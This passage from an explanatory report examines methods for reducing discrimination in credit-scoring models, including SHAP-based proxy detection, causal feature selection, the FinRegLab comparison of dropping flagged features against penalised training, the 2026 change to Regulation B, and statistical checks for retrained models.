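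Navya and colleagues conclude that models can discriminate through proxies while passing standard fairness tests. Their models that predict gender support the narrower claim that removing gender from the data does not remove information about it. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) requires a proxy both to predict the protected attribute and to affect the model's output. Predicting gender tests only the first requirement. Training an inspector to predict gender from the credit models' SHAP values would have tested both together.

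### Changing how a feature is coded

A feature's SHAP score also depends on how the data team records it. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied this in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, using census data on 46,144 people in Virginia. They trained an XGBoost model to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then replaced exact age with age ranges and trained it again.

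Age became less important as the ranges widened. For some people, its SHAP rank changed by as many as 20 places. Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped three to five places. A 20-place shift is possible with only eight original features because the researchers split each categorical feature into several yes-or-no columns.

Merging categories had a similar effect. When the researchers kept one racial category separate and combined all the others, the average SHAP value of race fell in every case. Merging White people with either Black or Asian people could bring the importance of race close to zero. This was partly because the model had less information about race, but Hwang and colleagues also found that importance moved to other features. A lower score for race can therefore mean that the model now gets some of the same information from those features.

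Splitting a feature into columns can also change a ranking by itself. Suppose an applicant's region has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.08 as one feature, but 0.02 in each of four columns. A team that ranks columns separately would place all four below a feature with a score of 0.05. The team can avoid this by adding up each person's signed SHAP values across the four columns, then averaging the absolute totals.

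A company can also deliberately make a model's explanations look harmless, so an auditor should not accept low SHAP values alone as evidence of fairness.

### Proxy or legitimate reason

Even with a perfect measure of group information, a lender would still face the harder decision of which features to keep. Income, for example, differs between groups but also affects whether people can repay. A lender that removed every feature that differs between groups would lose most of the information it needs, but allowing any feature that predicts repayment would let in almost any proxy for group membership.

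Whether a feature is a legitimate input depends on the decision. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) gives the example of a postal code, which is legitimate for flood insurance because it indicates flood risk. In university admissions, a postal code has no bearing on merit and is probably a proxy for race or social class. For lending, the paper describes income, employment and debts as likely to be legitimate.

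One definition, which Nirek Sharma traces to the US Federal Reserve, treats a feature as a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with a group. The purchase score in the SHAP developers' simulation would be a proxy, because it predicted recorded defaults only by indicating who was a woman. Income predicts repayment among women and among men separately, so it would not count as one. Sharma objects that this definition makes a feature's status as a proxy depend on one prediction task and ignores how strongly the feature reveals the group.

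People often decide by agreement which features are acceptable. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, but lenders generally accept them as inputs. Length of credit history is a less clear case, because it helps predict repayment but can reveal an applicant's age. Removing a feature can also make predictions worse. In Nirek Sharma's test on Californian census data, the lowest levels of education indicated membership of one racial category, and removing education reduced the AUC for predicting income from 0.896 to 0.887. Adjusting education to reveal less about race preserved between 51% and 89% of its contribution to AUC across three stronger settings of one adjustment method.

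### Causal feature selection

Causal methods try to separate acceptable from unacceptable links between a group and a prediction. They describe the data with a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A strict rule would exclude every feature that the protected attribute influences, directly or through other features. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) describes the usual exception for "resolving variables", which a protected attribute influences in a way that practitioners accept as non-discriminatory.

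Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, turned this idea into a selection procedure. They call the accepted features admissible, and people must choose them in advance. A model is then causally fair if changing a person's group, while holding the admissible features fixed, would not change the distribution of its predictions. The procedure keeps two kinds of additional feature:

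- features that are independent of the protected attribute once some set of admissible features is known
- features that reveal the group but add no information about the outcome beyond the features already kept

It drops the rest. The invented example below treats income as admissible and sex as the protected attribute.

| Feature | Related to sex among people with equal income | Adds information about repayment | Decision |
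|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | No | Yes | Keep |
| Magazine subscription | Yes | No | Keep |
| Choice of shops | Yes | Yes | Drop |

If women had lower incomes and therefore saved less, a simple correlation test would flag savings as a proxy for gender. The causal procedure keeps savings because people have already agreed that income may affect the decision. SHAP scores cannot show whether a feature is linked to gender only through an accepted variable like income.

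The procedure runs statistical tests of independence on features, either one at a time or in batches, so no one has to draw the causal graph. Batching reduced the number of tests from 525 to 81 on German Credit and from 125 to 23 on Adult. In a simulation with 1,000 features, it also reduced the number of wrongly dropped features from about 47 to fewer than five.

On the real data sets, models trained on the selected features were fairer than models trained on all the features, with little loss of accuracy. On German Credit, the dependence between predictions and the protected attribute, given the admissible features, was 0.002, compared with 0.018 for the recorded outcomes. On Adult, the figures were 0.01 and 0.03. Galhotra and colleagues also tried training a model to predict the protected attribute and dropping the features most important to that model. This simpler approach found some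 proxies but missed others.

#### What the method assumes

The choice of admissible features can decide the result before any test is run. On COMPAS, Galhotra and colleagues treated prior convictions, age and the severity of the charge as admissible. These features were correlated with race and affected the fairness of the final model. Treating age as admissible also exempted it from testing, although Pelegrina and colleagues' scores would have flagged it first.

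The method also assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables connected in the causal graph are dependent in the data. The two coin-flip features violate this assumption. Each is independent of the group, so each would pass the first test, even though together they reveal the group completely. Faithfulness can also fail when a protected attribute affects a feature through two paths that cancel each other out.

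Even if the assumption holds, testing too few cases can make a proxy look harmless, because the procedure keeps a feature when it finds no dependence. A test on 1,000 people would usually miss a correlation of 0.02, but many features with correlations that weak could together reveal a group. The same test would usually detect the 25 weak proxies in the earlier example, whose correlation with the group is 0.2.

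Features that reveal the group but add nothing about the outcome are harmless only if the trained model ignores them, as an ideal classifier would. Galhotra and colleagues found that some of these features contributed to their real models' predictions. They regard this as a benefit for prediction, but it also weakens the guarantee of fairness. A cautious lender could leave these features out and expect to lose little accuracy.

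When a dataset has many features, a strict version of the method may leave too few to use. *Fairness-Aware Streaming Feature Selection with Causal Graphs* (2024) points out that almost all features in such a dataset have some relation to the protected attribute. It builds one graph for the protected attribute and another for the outcome, then looks for features to replace those that appear in both. *Fair Causal Feature Selection* (2023) likewise begins with features closely linked to the outcome and tests which are independent of the protected attribute once other features are known.

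Causal selection is most useful when a lender can defend its list of admissible features and has enough data for reliable tests. The lender must state which differences between groups it accepts, a choice that an importance ranking leaves hidden. But the tests cannot show that the list is right, and people who disagree about whether income is a fair basis for lending will get different feature sets from the same data.

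### When dropping a feature harms the group

A feature can identify a disadvantaged group and still help its members. Suppose few of the group's members have a conventional credit history, but 60 of its 100 applicants have a record of paying rent on time. Hardly anyone in the comparison group has one, because most own their homes. The lender approves applicants whose predicted probability of repayment is at least 80%.

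| Disadvantaged applicants | Number | Share who repay | Decision with rent records | Decision without rent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of on-time rent | 60 | 90% | Approve | Refuse |
| No such record | 40 | 50% | Refuse | Refuse |

Without rent records, the model cannot tell these applicants apart, so it predicts the average of 74% for each and refuses them all. A proxy test would flag the rent record because it almost identifies the group, but removing the record would deny 60 people a loan, 54 of whom would have repaid.

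Leaving out the protected attribute itself can have the same effect, as with the fintech lender's model that overestimated women's risk. If women repay more often than men with the same financial record, a model without sex as an input will rate women as riskier than they are.

Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, dispute the general form of this argument by showing that leaving out group membership can reduce discrimination. Researchers often assume that leaving it out harms everyone, because they expect extra features to make predictions more accurate for every group. In the rent example, leaving out a proxy has the opposite effect, so a lender has to check whether the feature helps the model recognise good payers within the disadvantaged group or mainly lowers the whole group's scores.

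## Dropping flagged features compared with searching for fairer models

A lender can make a model fairer by dropping features, or by keeping them all and training the model to treat groups more equally. The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from FinRegLab, a US non-profit that studies technology in finance, working with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University. They reported their first results in a short workshop paper, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), and their final results in a full report with the same title (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023).

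Seven companies that sell software for building or explaining models took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers gave each company the same credit models and asked which features contributed most to the disparity between groups, then asked for fairer models that would predict about as well. The researchers also ran several open-source tools, and kept the companies anonymous in the results.

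### The credit data and models

The data came from one of the three nationwide US credit bureaus. The researchers selected more than 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. Their models predicted who would fall seriously behind on a card, have card debt written off or go bankrupt within two years. The 652 features covered debts, payment history, credit limits and recent applications, with extra flags for missing and extreme values. The bureau insisted on hiding the names of some features, which limited how much the companies could use their own judgement.

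The researchers estimated applicants' race from their names and where they lived, and compared Black and Hispanic applicants with non-Hispanic White applicants. They built four models and set each model's threshold so that the predicted default rate among approved applicants was 5%.

| Model | Features | AUC | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 | 0.66 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 | 0.68 |
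| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 | 0.73 |
| Large neural network | 652 | 0.860 | 0.81 |

The two models with all the features were more accurate than the two with 44, and their AIR was closer to one. The researchers had chosen the 44 features with the LASSO, without regard to race. Blattner and colleagues suggest that the LASSO may have kept features that predict both default and race, and that each feature has more influence when there are fewer of them. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of features, but it does not support the idea that smaller models are naturally fairer. None of the models had been through a real lender's fair-lending review, so their AIRs are probably lower than those of models in use.

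### How the tools flagged features

Each method produced a list of the ten features that contributed most to the disparity in a model. Six of the 11 methods used SHAP values:

- One ranked features by their correlation with race, then kept the ten with the highest mean absolute SHAP.
- One trained a second model to predict race, and multiplied each feature's SHAP importance in that model by its importance in the credit model.
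- Two were similar but used the AIR to judge each feature's effect. One of them treated related features as a family.
- Two compared average SHAP values between the groups, either for predicted probabilities or for approval decisions.

Two more methods combined a different importance score with each feature's correlation to race. One used LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction, and the other used permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much accuracy falls.

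The last three methods did not use feature importance. One listed the features that best predicted race. The other two took one feature at a time, either deleted applicants with unusually high or low values or replaced those values with the average, and measured the change in disparity. This is a crude form of fixed-model removal, so a poor result for these two methods is only weak evidence against more careful versions.

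Even the methods that compared average SHAP values ranked features by the absolute size of the difference, so they could flag a feature that strongly narrows the gap. A lender that dropped that feature would widen the gap.

### Whether the flagged features mattered

To test the lists, the researchers gave more weight to some White applicants and less to others until a flagged feature had the same distribution in both groups. They did not retrain the model. If the AIR rose more than it did for randomly chosen features, they took this as evidence that the tool had found a real source of disparity.

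| Methods | Better than random features | Average rise in AIR |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP importance (6) | 98% | 0.17 |
| LIME or permutation importance (2) | 88% | 0.17 |
| No importance score (3) | 19% | 0.06 |

These figures are for one flagged feature at a time. When the researchers equalised the top three together, the SHAP-based methods did better than random features 83% of the time, while LIME and permutation importance did so 94% of the time. A lender therefore needs some measure of importance, but this test gives no reason to prefer SHAP to the alternatives.

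Reweighting people also changes every feature correlated with the flagged one. Suppose a model refuses everyone with late payments and does not use past bankruptcies. In both groups, 80% of people with a bankruptcy have late payments, compared with 20% of everyone else.

| | Disadvantaged group | Comparison group | Comparison group after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past bankruptcy | 40% | 20% | 40% |
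| Late payments | 44% | 32% | 44% |
| Approved | 56% | 68% | 56% |

Reweighting the comparison group to equalise bankruptcies between the groups raises the adverse impact ratio (AIR) from 0.82 to 1, even though the model doesn't use bankruptcies and dropping them would change nothing. The ratio rises because the reweighted comparison group appears riskier and its approval rate falls, while the disadvantaged group's approvals stay the same.

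The random benchmark shows how strong this effect may be in the real data. In the logistic regression, equalising a random feature raised the AIR by 0.14, nearly as much as the 0.18 for a flagged feature. The difference was clearer in the XGBoost model, where a random feature raised it by 0.04 and a flagged feature by 0.12. Blattner and colleagues therefore warn readers to interpret a flagged feature as a sign of a broader difference between applicants.

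A second test is closer to what happens when a lender acts on the list. Without retraining the model, the researchers changed the values of all ten flagged features in the direction that should help minority applicants, and left the other features alone. They measured the effect with the AIR and the standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the gap between the groups' average predictions divided by the standard deviation of all predictions. The SHAP-based methods reduced the SMD 86% of the time, but they made approvals more equal, as measured by the AIR, only 41% of the time. For the XGBoost model, only 4% of all the lists improved the AIR, and the average AIR fell from 0.63 to 0.51.

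### Agreement between tools

If the tools listed different features, a lender's choice of software would determine which features it dropped. Two SHAP-based lists shared an average of 5.5 of their ten features for the models with 44 features, but only 2.1 for the models with 652.

| Pairs of lists | Shared features, 44-feature models | Shared features, 652-feature models |
|---|---|---|
| Both SHAP-based | 5.5 | 2.1 |
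| LIME and permutation importance | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| Both without importance scores | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The most reliable methods | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| Expected by chance | 2.3 | 0.2 |

The last row gives the average overlap between two random lists of ten features, which is 10 × 10 divided by the number of features. The SHAP-based lists overlapped far more than random lists would, especially for the larger models. But two vendors could tell the same lender to drop mostly different features.

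Some of the disagreement was between features with similar content, such as two measures of card balances. When the researchers sorted features into 14 categories of information, the overlap between SHAP-based lists for the larger models rose from 2.1 to 3.6, and the overlap for the most reliable methods rose from 5.7 to 6.8. This supports scoring groups of related features, although with so few categories some of the extra agreement is due to chance.

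The same tool also flagged different features for different models. The lists for the XGBoost model and the large neural network shared only 3.6 features on average, although both models used the same data and had similar accuracy. A list of flagged features describes one model and may not apply to the new model that retraining produces.

### Dropping features and automated search

The researchers then asked the companies for less discriminatory alternatives, meaning models that serve the same business purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. Two companies recommended dropping flagged features and retraining. A third kept the features and gave different weights to people in the training data.

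Three other methods searched automatically through many possible models. The research team's own method used joint optimisation, which penalises disparity during training. In simplified form, the model minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda\,|\mathrm{SMD}|$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the model fairer and usually less accurate. Training with a range of $\lambda$ values gives the lender several models to choose from.

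The second method added adversarial debiasing, in which another model predicts each person's group from the credit model's output. Training adjusts the credit model until these predictions are poor enough. Mougan and colleagues' inspector is similar, but it audits a finished model, whereas here the predictions guide training. The third method searched many combinations of features and training settings without using race, and a separate team measured the fairness of each result.

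For the XGBoost model, the better of the two recommendations to drop features reduced disparity but also greatly reduced accuracy. The other reduced accuracy without making the model fairer. Reweighting the training data changed almost nothing, perhaps because the company that did this used only four different weights.

All three automated searches found fairer models. The table shows the fairest model from each search when everyone with a predicted default risk below 20% is approved. The AIRs are calculated from the approval rates.

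| Original model | Minority approvals | White approvals | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 56% → 66% | 78% → 80% | 0.72 → 0.83 |
| XGBoost | 56% → 67% | 78% → 78% | 0.72 → 0.86 |
| XGBoost | 56% → 76% | 78% → 86% | 0.72 → 0.88 |
| Logistic regression | 58% → 79% | 78% → 84% | 0.74 → 0.94 |
| Logistic regression | 56% → 66% | 76% → 79% | 0.74 → 0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 57% → 79% | 80% → 82% | 0.71 → 0.96 |

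Blattner and colleagues report that the AIR typically rises by about 0.10 for a loss of about 0.025 in AUC. They show the results for models with dropped features only in charts. One of these charts, in FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), has an AUC scale labelled from 0.855 to 0.870, so dropping features probably lowered AUC by no more than about 0.02. The fairest automated models lost a similar amount of AUC but, unlike the models with dropped features, became much fairer.

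The approval rates overstate the gain somewhat. In most rows, the new models approved more people in both groups at the same threshold, and the AIR tends to rise when a lender approves more people, whatever model it uses. A stricter comparison would adjust the thresholds so that the old and new models approved the same number of people. Higher approval rates don't explain the whole gain, however, because the automated methods also did well on the SMD, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

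More approvals also meant more loans to people who later defaulted. But the report's figures on lending errors are unreliable. According to one, a search cut wrong refusals of White applicants by 24 percentage points, which is impossible because the starting rate was about 10%.

Four companies had also built their own credit models, and searches for alternatives to five of these models gave similar results. Three of the searches dropped features, which usually reduced accuracy and did not consistently improve fairness. One of the three raised the AIR substantially with a small loss of accuracy, but it started from a weaker model, and the SMD did not show the same improvement. The other two searches used adversarial debiasing, and both produced a range of fairer models.

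#### A different population

The researchers repeated the tests on a second data set, which included more applicants from areas with many Black and Hispanic households. The minority share rose from 20% to 28%, and the gap in default rates between the groups grew from 9 to 15 percentage points. The models became less accurate and mostly less fair, although some simpler ones had a smaller disparity on the SMD. The alternatives from the automated searches were still clearly fairer than the original models.

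Running the searches again on the new data brought little further improvement. When the companies had no race data for the new applicants and had to predict it, reaching the same level of fairness lowered AUC by only another 0.01 to 0.02. A lender with limited data on race could therefore still use these methods, although few companies attempted this part of the study.

### Why the diagnosis did not lead to a remedy

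The tools could identify features related to the disparity, but dropping those features did little to reduce it. One likely reason is that a retrained model could use the many substitutes in the data. A company that built its own XGBoost model found 152 duplicates among the 652 features. Even without exact duplicates, a list of ten features covers only a small part of the information about race in hundreds of credit records.

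The tools also tended to flag features the model needed. Most looked for features that were both important and correlated with race, and important features usually predict default. In the test data, 22% of minority applicants defaulted, compared with 13% of White applicants. An accurate model will therefore predict higher average risk for minority applicants, whichever features it uses. Blattner and colleagues attribute much of this difference to past discrimination and its lasting effects.

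A further reason is that dropping a feature is all or nothing. In the invented credit score with income, tenure and region, a lender could gain by adjusting all the weights instead. Suppose the three features are uncorrelated and the original weights give the most accurate predictions. Dropping a feature then leaves the other weights unchanged and adds the square of its weight to the mean squared error.

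| Model | Weight of income | Weight of tenure | Weight of region | Gap | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0 |
| Without region | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.040 |
| Adjusted to the same gap | 0.51 | 0.33 | −0.08 | −0.15 | 0.025 |
| Without income | 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.360 |
| Adjusted to the same gap | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.125 |

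Adjusting the weights gives the same gap as dropping income for about a third of the added error. The cheapest adjustment changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the groups' averages on that feature. If $w_j$ is the weight of the feature that the lender would otherwise drop, and $\delta_k$ is the difference in group averages on feature $k$, the added error is

$$w_j^2 \times \frac{\delta_j^2}{\sum_k \delta_k^2}$$

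Dropping the feature causes some error, and the fraction is the share of that error the lender still has to accept. For income it is 0.09 / 0.26, or 35%. If 100 features all differed equally between the groups, it would be 1%. Real features are correlated, so the exact figures would differ, but a method that can make small changes to hundreds of weights has many more ways to narrow a gap than one that can only delete features.

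This freedom can also produce models that are hard to defend. In the last row of the table, the weight on region is now positive, so an applicant gets a higher score for living where more people default. This narrows the gap because more of the disadvantaged group live in such regions, but it has nothing to do with the applicant's own ability to repay. A lender could forbid such reversals during training, though this would make the model somewhat less accurate or less fair. The lender should at least check for them, and SHAP values are useful for this.

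With penalised training, the lender still has to collect and check every feature. It also needs actual or estimated group membership for the people in its training data. No single automated method was best for every model and measure of fairness. Blattner and colleagues suspect that each method did best on the measure it was trained to improve.

### How far the results conflict with REFRESH

REFRESH also uses SHAP values to remove features, and Sharma and colleagues report that it found fairer models. But the two studies tested different methods. In the FinRegLab study, the companies listed features to drop, and the researchers retrained the models without them. REFRESH works with groups of correlated features, adds new features as well as removing old ones, and measures the fairness of every model it trains.

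In the FinRegLab study, dropping flagged features from the logistic regression left too few of the original 44 for a useful model, so the researchers used the LASSO to choose replacements from the rest of the data. Some of the resulting models were more accurate than the original, and a few were also fairer. Blattner and colleagues regard this as partly a side effect of the replacement step. This matters to a lender considering REFRESH because it suggests that replacing features can work when deleting them does not.

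One of the successful automated searches was a form of feature selection, since it tried many combinations of features and settings, and a separate team measured their fairness. The study is therefore evidence against dropping flagged features and assuming that the new model will be fairer, not against changing a model's features in general. Blattner and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that a diagnosis does not help if lenders use it "mechanically".

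The two studies' results are also more consistent than their conclusions. REFRESH probably narrowed the parity gap on the Home Credit data by less than one percentage point. The automated searches in the FinRegLab study achieved much larger improvements, but with different data and fairness measures. Sharma and colleagues did not compare REFRESH with penalised training, and the FinRegLab study did not include a method that exchanges groups of correlated features. A fair test would run both methods on the same data and train the same number of models for each.

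The FinRegLab results also include only two recommendations to drop features from the researchers' models and three searches that dropped features from the companies' own models. Hidden feature names made it harder for the companies to choose well. Experienced vendors failed with this approach, though a careful lender might still succeed. But a lender that can use penalised training should compare any plan to drop features against it, and adopt the plan only if it does better.

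### The law on less discriminatory alternatives

The idea of a less discriminatory alternative comes from the US law on disparate impact, which covers practices that look neutral but harm a protected group more than others. A case has three steps:

1. The person or agency bringing the case shows that a practice causes a disproportionate harm, such as a much lower approval rate.
2. The lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default.
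3. The other side can still win by showing that a different practice would reasonably meet that need with less harm.

Before machine learning, lenders usually looked for fairer models by examining one feature at a time. They might replace income with the debt-to-income ratio, or leave a feature out. The FinRegLab study suggests that this method suits a model with a few dozen features better than one with hundreds.

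Regulators never settled how much accuracy a lender must give up for an alternative. FinRegLab reports one suggestion to use the range of performance that a lender already accepts when it validates its models. For example, if a lender accepts any AUC above 0.85, a model with an AUC of 0.855 and a higher AIR would count as an alternative to one with an AUC of 0.871. Regulators also left unclear whether a model counts if it helps one protected group and harms another, and whether lenders always have to search. In 2023, officials of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer credit, called rigorous searches a critical part of compliance, but the bureau had issued no formal guidance.

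#### The federal change of 2026

The CFPB has since reversed its position. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, referred to an "effects test" for lending. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the change to an April 2025 executive order that directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact. The CFPB proposed removing the test in November 2025 and published the final rule on April 22, 2026. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and made no changes to the proposal in response, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

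The dispute is about what Congress authorised in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the CFPB argues that the Act contains no language about effects and that the original regulation relied only on the Act's legislative history. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) answers that Congress, the courts and regulators have supported the disparate-impact test for 50 years. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. When Blattner and colleagues wrote, it had not ruled on such claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, although lower courts had recognised them. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

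The CFPB had changed its practice before the rule took effect. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau told Congress in the spring that its examiners no longer used disparate impact and looked for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

At least two lawsuits challenge the rule. According to Rouzer, the plaintiffs in the October 29 case are the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations. The National Consumer Law Center and the Legal Defense Fund represent them, so the Center's commentary on the rule comes from the plaintiffs' counsel. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second suit.

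#### Where the duty remains

Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the rule will matter most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some small-business credit. The FinRegLab study was about credit cards, where the federal regulation that gave lenders a reason to search for alternatives no longer includes the disparate-impact test.

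State law can still provide one. New Jersey, for example, has its own disparate-impact rule, though the mortgage industry has asked a federal court to strike it down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The industry argues that the rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race, which federal law forbids.

The same objection could affect the choice of method. Joint optimisation and adversarial debiasing use race during training, even though the finished model does not take it as an input. Some lenders already feared in 2023 that this would count as treating applicants differently by race. According to FinRegLab, others let their compliance teams use such methods but did not let the teams that build the models use them. Now that the effects test is gone from Regulation B, a card lender has less legal reason to accept that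 risk. It could instead search for fairer models by varying features and settings without using race, and have a separate team measure the results.

The European Union's AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, as Blattner and colleagues noted when the law was still a proposal. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for such systems to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

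## Checking the retrained model

Whichever method produced the new feature set, the lender has to train a model on it and measure its accuracy, fairness and robustness directly. Retraining exposes the most common failure, in which the new model relies on other features in place of the ones the lender dropped.

The measurements should match the lender's aim. To compare approval rates, the lender should set the thresholds so that the old and new models approve the same number of people. To test robustness to altered applications, it should change test applications in ways applicants could, and count how many decisions flip. The lender should also tune both models with equal care. Sharma and colleagues kept XGBoost's settings the same for every candidate because changing them made little difference, but they warn that larger changes to the feature set may require new settings.

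Deleting features from the existing model does not show how a model retrained without them would perform. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models to predict whether medical supplies travelled by air. Setting the five features with the highest SHAP scores to their averages changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for five random features. This test shows only that the trained models clearly used those features.

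### Data for the final test

A lender needs one set of data to train models, a second to choose between them, and a third for the final test. The lender must not use the third set to rank features, select them or set the threshold. The final test can then reveal a model that looks fair only on the cases used to choose it.

Black, Gillis and Hall warn in *D-Hacking* (2024) that fairness gains may not carry over to new data, and that requiring companies to report gains on training data could invite manipulation, according to the summary in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024).

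Researchers can make the same mistake. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes a search that chooses among candidate models by their scores on the test data. The search's lead over four other methods may therefore be partly due to picking a model that happened to do well on that data.

With only 1,000 cases, a three-way split leaves few in each part. The lender can instead divide the data into five parts and repeat the entire selection five times, each time testing on a different part that the selection did not use. The average result measures the selection procedure rather than any single set of features, because the procedure may choose different features each time.

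### Four baselines

| Baseline | Failure that it can expose |
|---|---|
| The original model | The new model is no fairer or more robust |
| Random removal of as many features | The SHAP ranking contributed nothing |
| An accuracy-only SHAP ranking with as many features | The gain came from having fewer features, and the fairness or robustness score added nothing |
| Training with a fairness constraint | The lender gave up more accuracy than it had to |

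One random removal is not enough, because it may be unusually good or bad. If the SHAP ranking were worthless, its feature set would still beat all 20 random ones about 5% of the time (1 in 21). The random sets should also follow the method's rules. If the method exchanges whole groups of correlated features, the random version should exchange the same number of groups, of similar size.

Training with a constraint can be hard to improve on. On the Adult data, Popoola and Sheppard's ordinary neural network had a parity gap of 0.305 and an AUC of 0.900. Giving different weights to people in the training data cut the gap to 0.165 and lowered the AUC only slightly, to 0.886. A different constraint cut the gap to 0.064, but the AUC fell to 0.669. A lender should therefore try more than one constraint and compare models that have similar accuracy.

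### Sampling error in a small test set

A gap between groups can also be due to chance. On German Credit with XGBoost, Vellaichamy and colleagues reported a gap in average predictions of 0.020 for ordinary SHAP selection and −0.038 for context-aware SHAP, but gave no margins of error.

To see how large those margins might be, assume a test set of 93 women and 207 men, and predictions with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. The standard error of the gap is then

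$$0.2 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{93} + \frac{1}{207}} \approx 0.025$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.05, on either side of each estimated gap. It runs from −0.03 to 0.07 for the first gap and from −0.09 to 0.01 for the second. Both intervals include zero, so a test of this size could not show that either model has a gap.

The change from one model to the other is a separate question. If both models have the same test applicants, some of the error is common to both and cancels. The standard error of the change is

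$$0.025 \times \sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' predictions within each group. The change of −0.058 would be statistically significant if $r$ were above about 0.3, which is likely for two models trained on the same data. Context-aware SHAP may therefore have shifted predictions for one sex relative to the other, but the test could not show whether this made the model fairer.

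Other fairness measures are less precise with the same 300 people. The rates below are also assumptions, and the last row assumes that 30% of each group defaults.

| Gap measured | People who count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictions | 93 women, 207 men | ±0.05 |
| Approval rates near 70% | 93 women, 207 men | ±0.11 |
| False positive rates near 50% | 28 women, 62 men | ±0.22 |

To measure the gap in approval rates to within two percentage points, the lender would need about 9,400 test cases with the same mix of women and men.

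These intervals account only for chance in who is in the test set, and retraining adds more variation. Popoola and Sheppard divided German Credit into five parts, trained and tested a network five times, and found an average parity gap of 0.315 with a standard deviation of 0.100, which reflects both sources of error. A lender should repeat the training several times and report the spread alongside the average.

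### The best of many candidates

A lender that tests many models and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap will tend to pick a model whose gap was underestimated by chance. Suppose every candidate has the same true gap of −0.10, and the measurements have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.025. The main REFRESH test had 121 candidates. With that many, the best one will look better than it is by a little over 2.5 standard errors on average, so its measured gap will be about −0.04, although it is no fairer than the rest.

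| Candidates | Average exaggeration, in standard errors | With a standard error of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| 121 | 2.6 | 0.06 |
| 5,050 | 3.7 | 0.09 |

The last row matches the number of feature sets in Brookhouse and Freitas's genetic search.

In practice, the candidates share a test set and most of their features, so their errors are similar and the exaggeration is smaller. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $r$, the figures in the table shrink by a factor of

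$$\sqrt{1-r}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the best of 121 models would look better than it is by about 0.8 standard errors.

Variation from retraining is separate for each model, so it doesn't cancel in this way. The parity gap in the REFRESH test varied by about 0.002 between runs, and Sharma and colleagues averaged three runs for each model, which leaves a standard error of about 0.001. Choosing the best of 121 models could exaggerate the improvement by about 0.003. The gains in that test were probably between 0.002 and 0.007, so chance could account for much of them.

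The lender can fix this by choosing a model on the second set of data and testing it once on the third. If a disappointing result leads the lender to choose another model, the third set has become part of the selection, and the lender needs new data for the next final test.

### Stability of the selection

Even if the chosen model passes, the lender should check whether the same procedure would choose the same features again, by repeating the whole selection many times and counting how often it keeps each feature. If the selected features vary, the lender cannot claim that the dropped features caused the problem. Changing one thing at a time between runs helps to show why the selection varies.

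| What to change | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|
| Random seed for training | Equally good models rely on different features |
| Rows of training data | The choice depends on who happened to be in the data |
| Background data | The background sample is too small |
| Model type | The ranking describes one kind of model more than the data |

Twenty repetitions give only a rough estimate of how often the procedure keeps a feature. If it keeps a feature in half of them, the true frequency could be between about 28% and 72%. A hundred repetitions narrow the range to about 40% to 60%.

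The lender should also count how often the procedure keeps at least one feature from each group of overlapping features. If features A and B are duplicates, the procedure may keep each half the time but always keep one. Separate counts would make both look unreliable, even though the model always has the information they carry.

#### Seeds and resampled data

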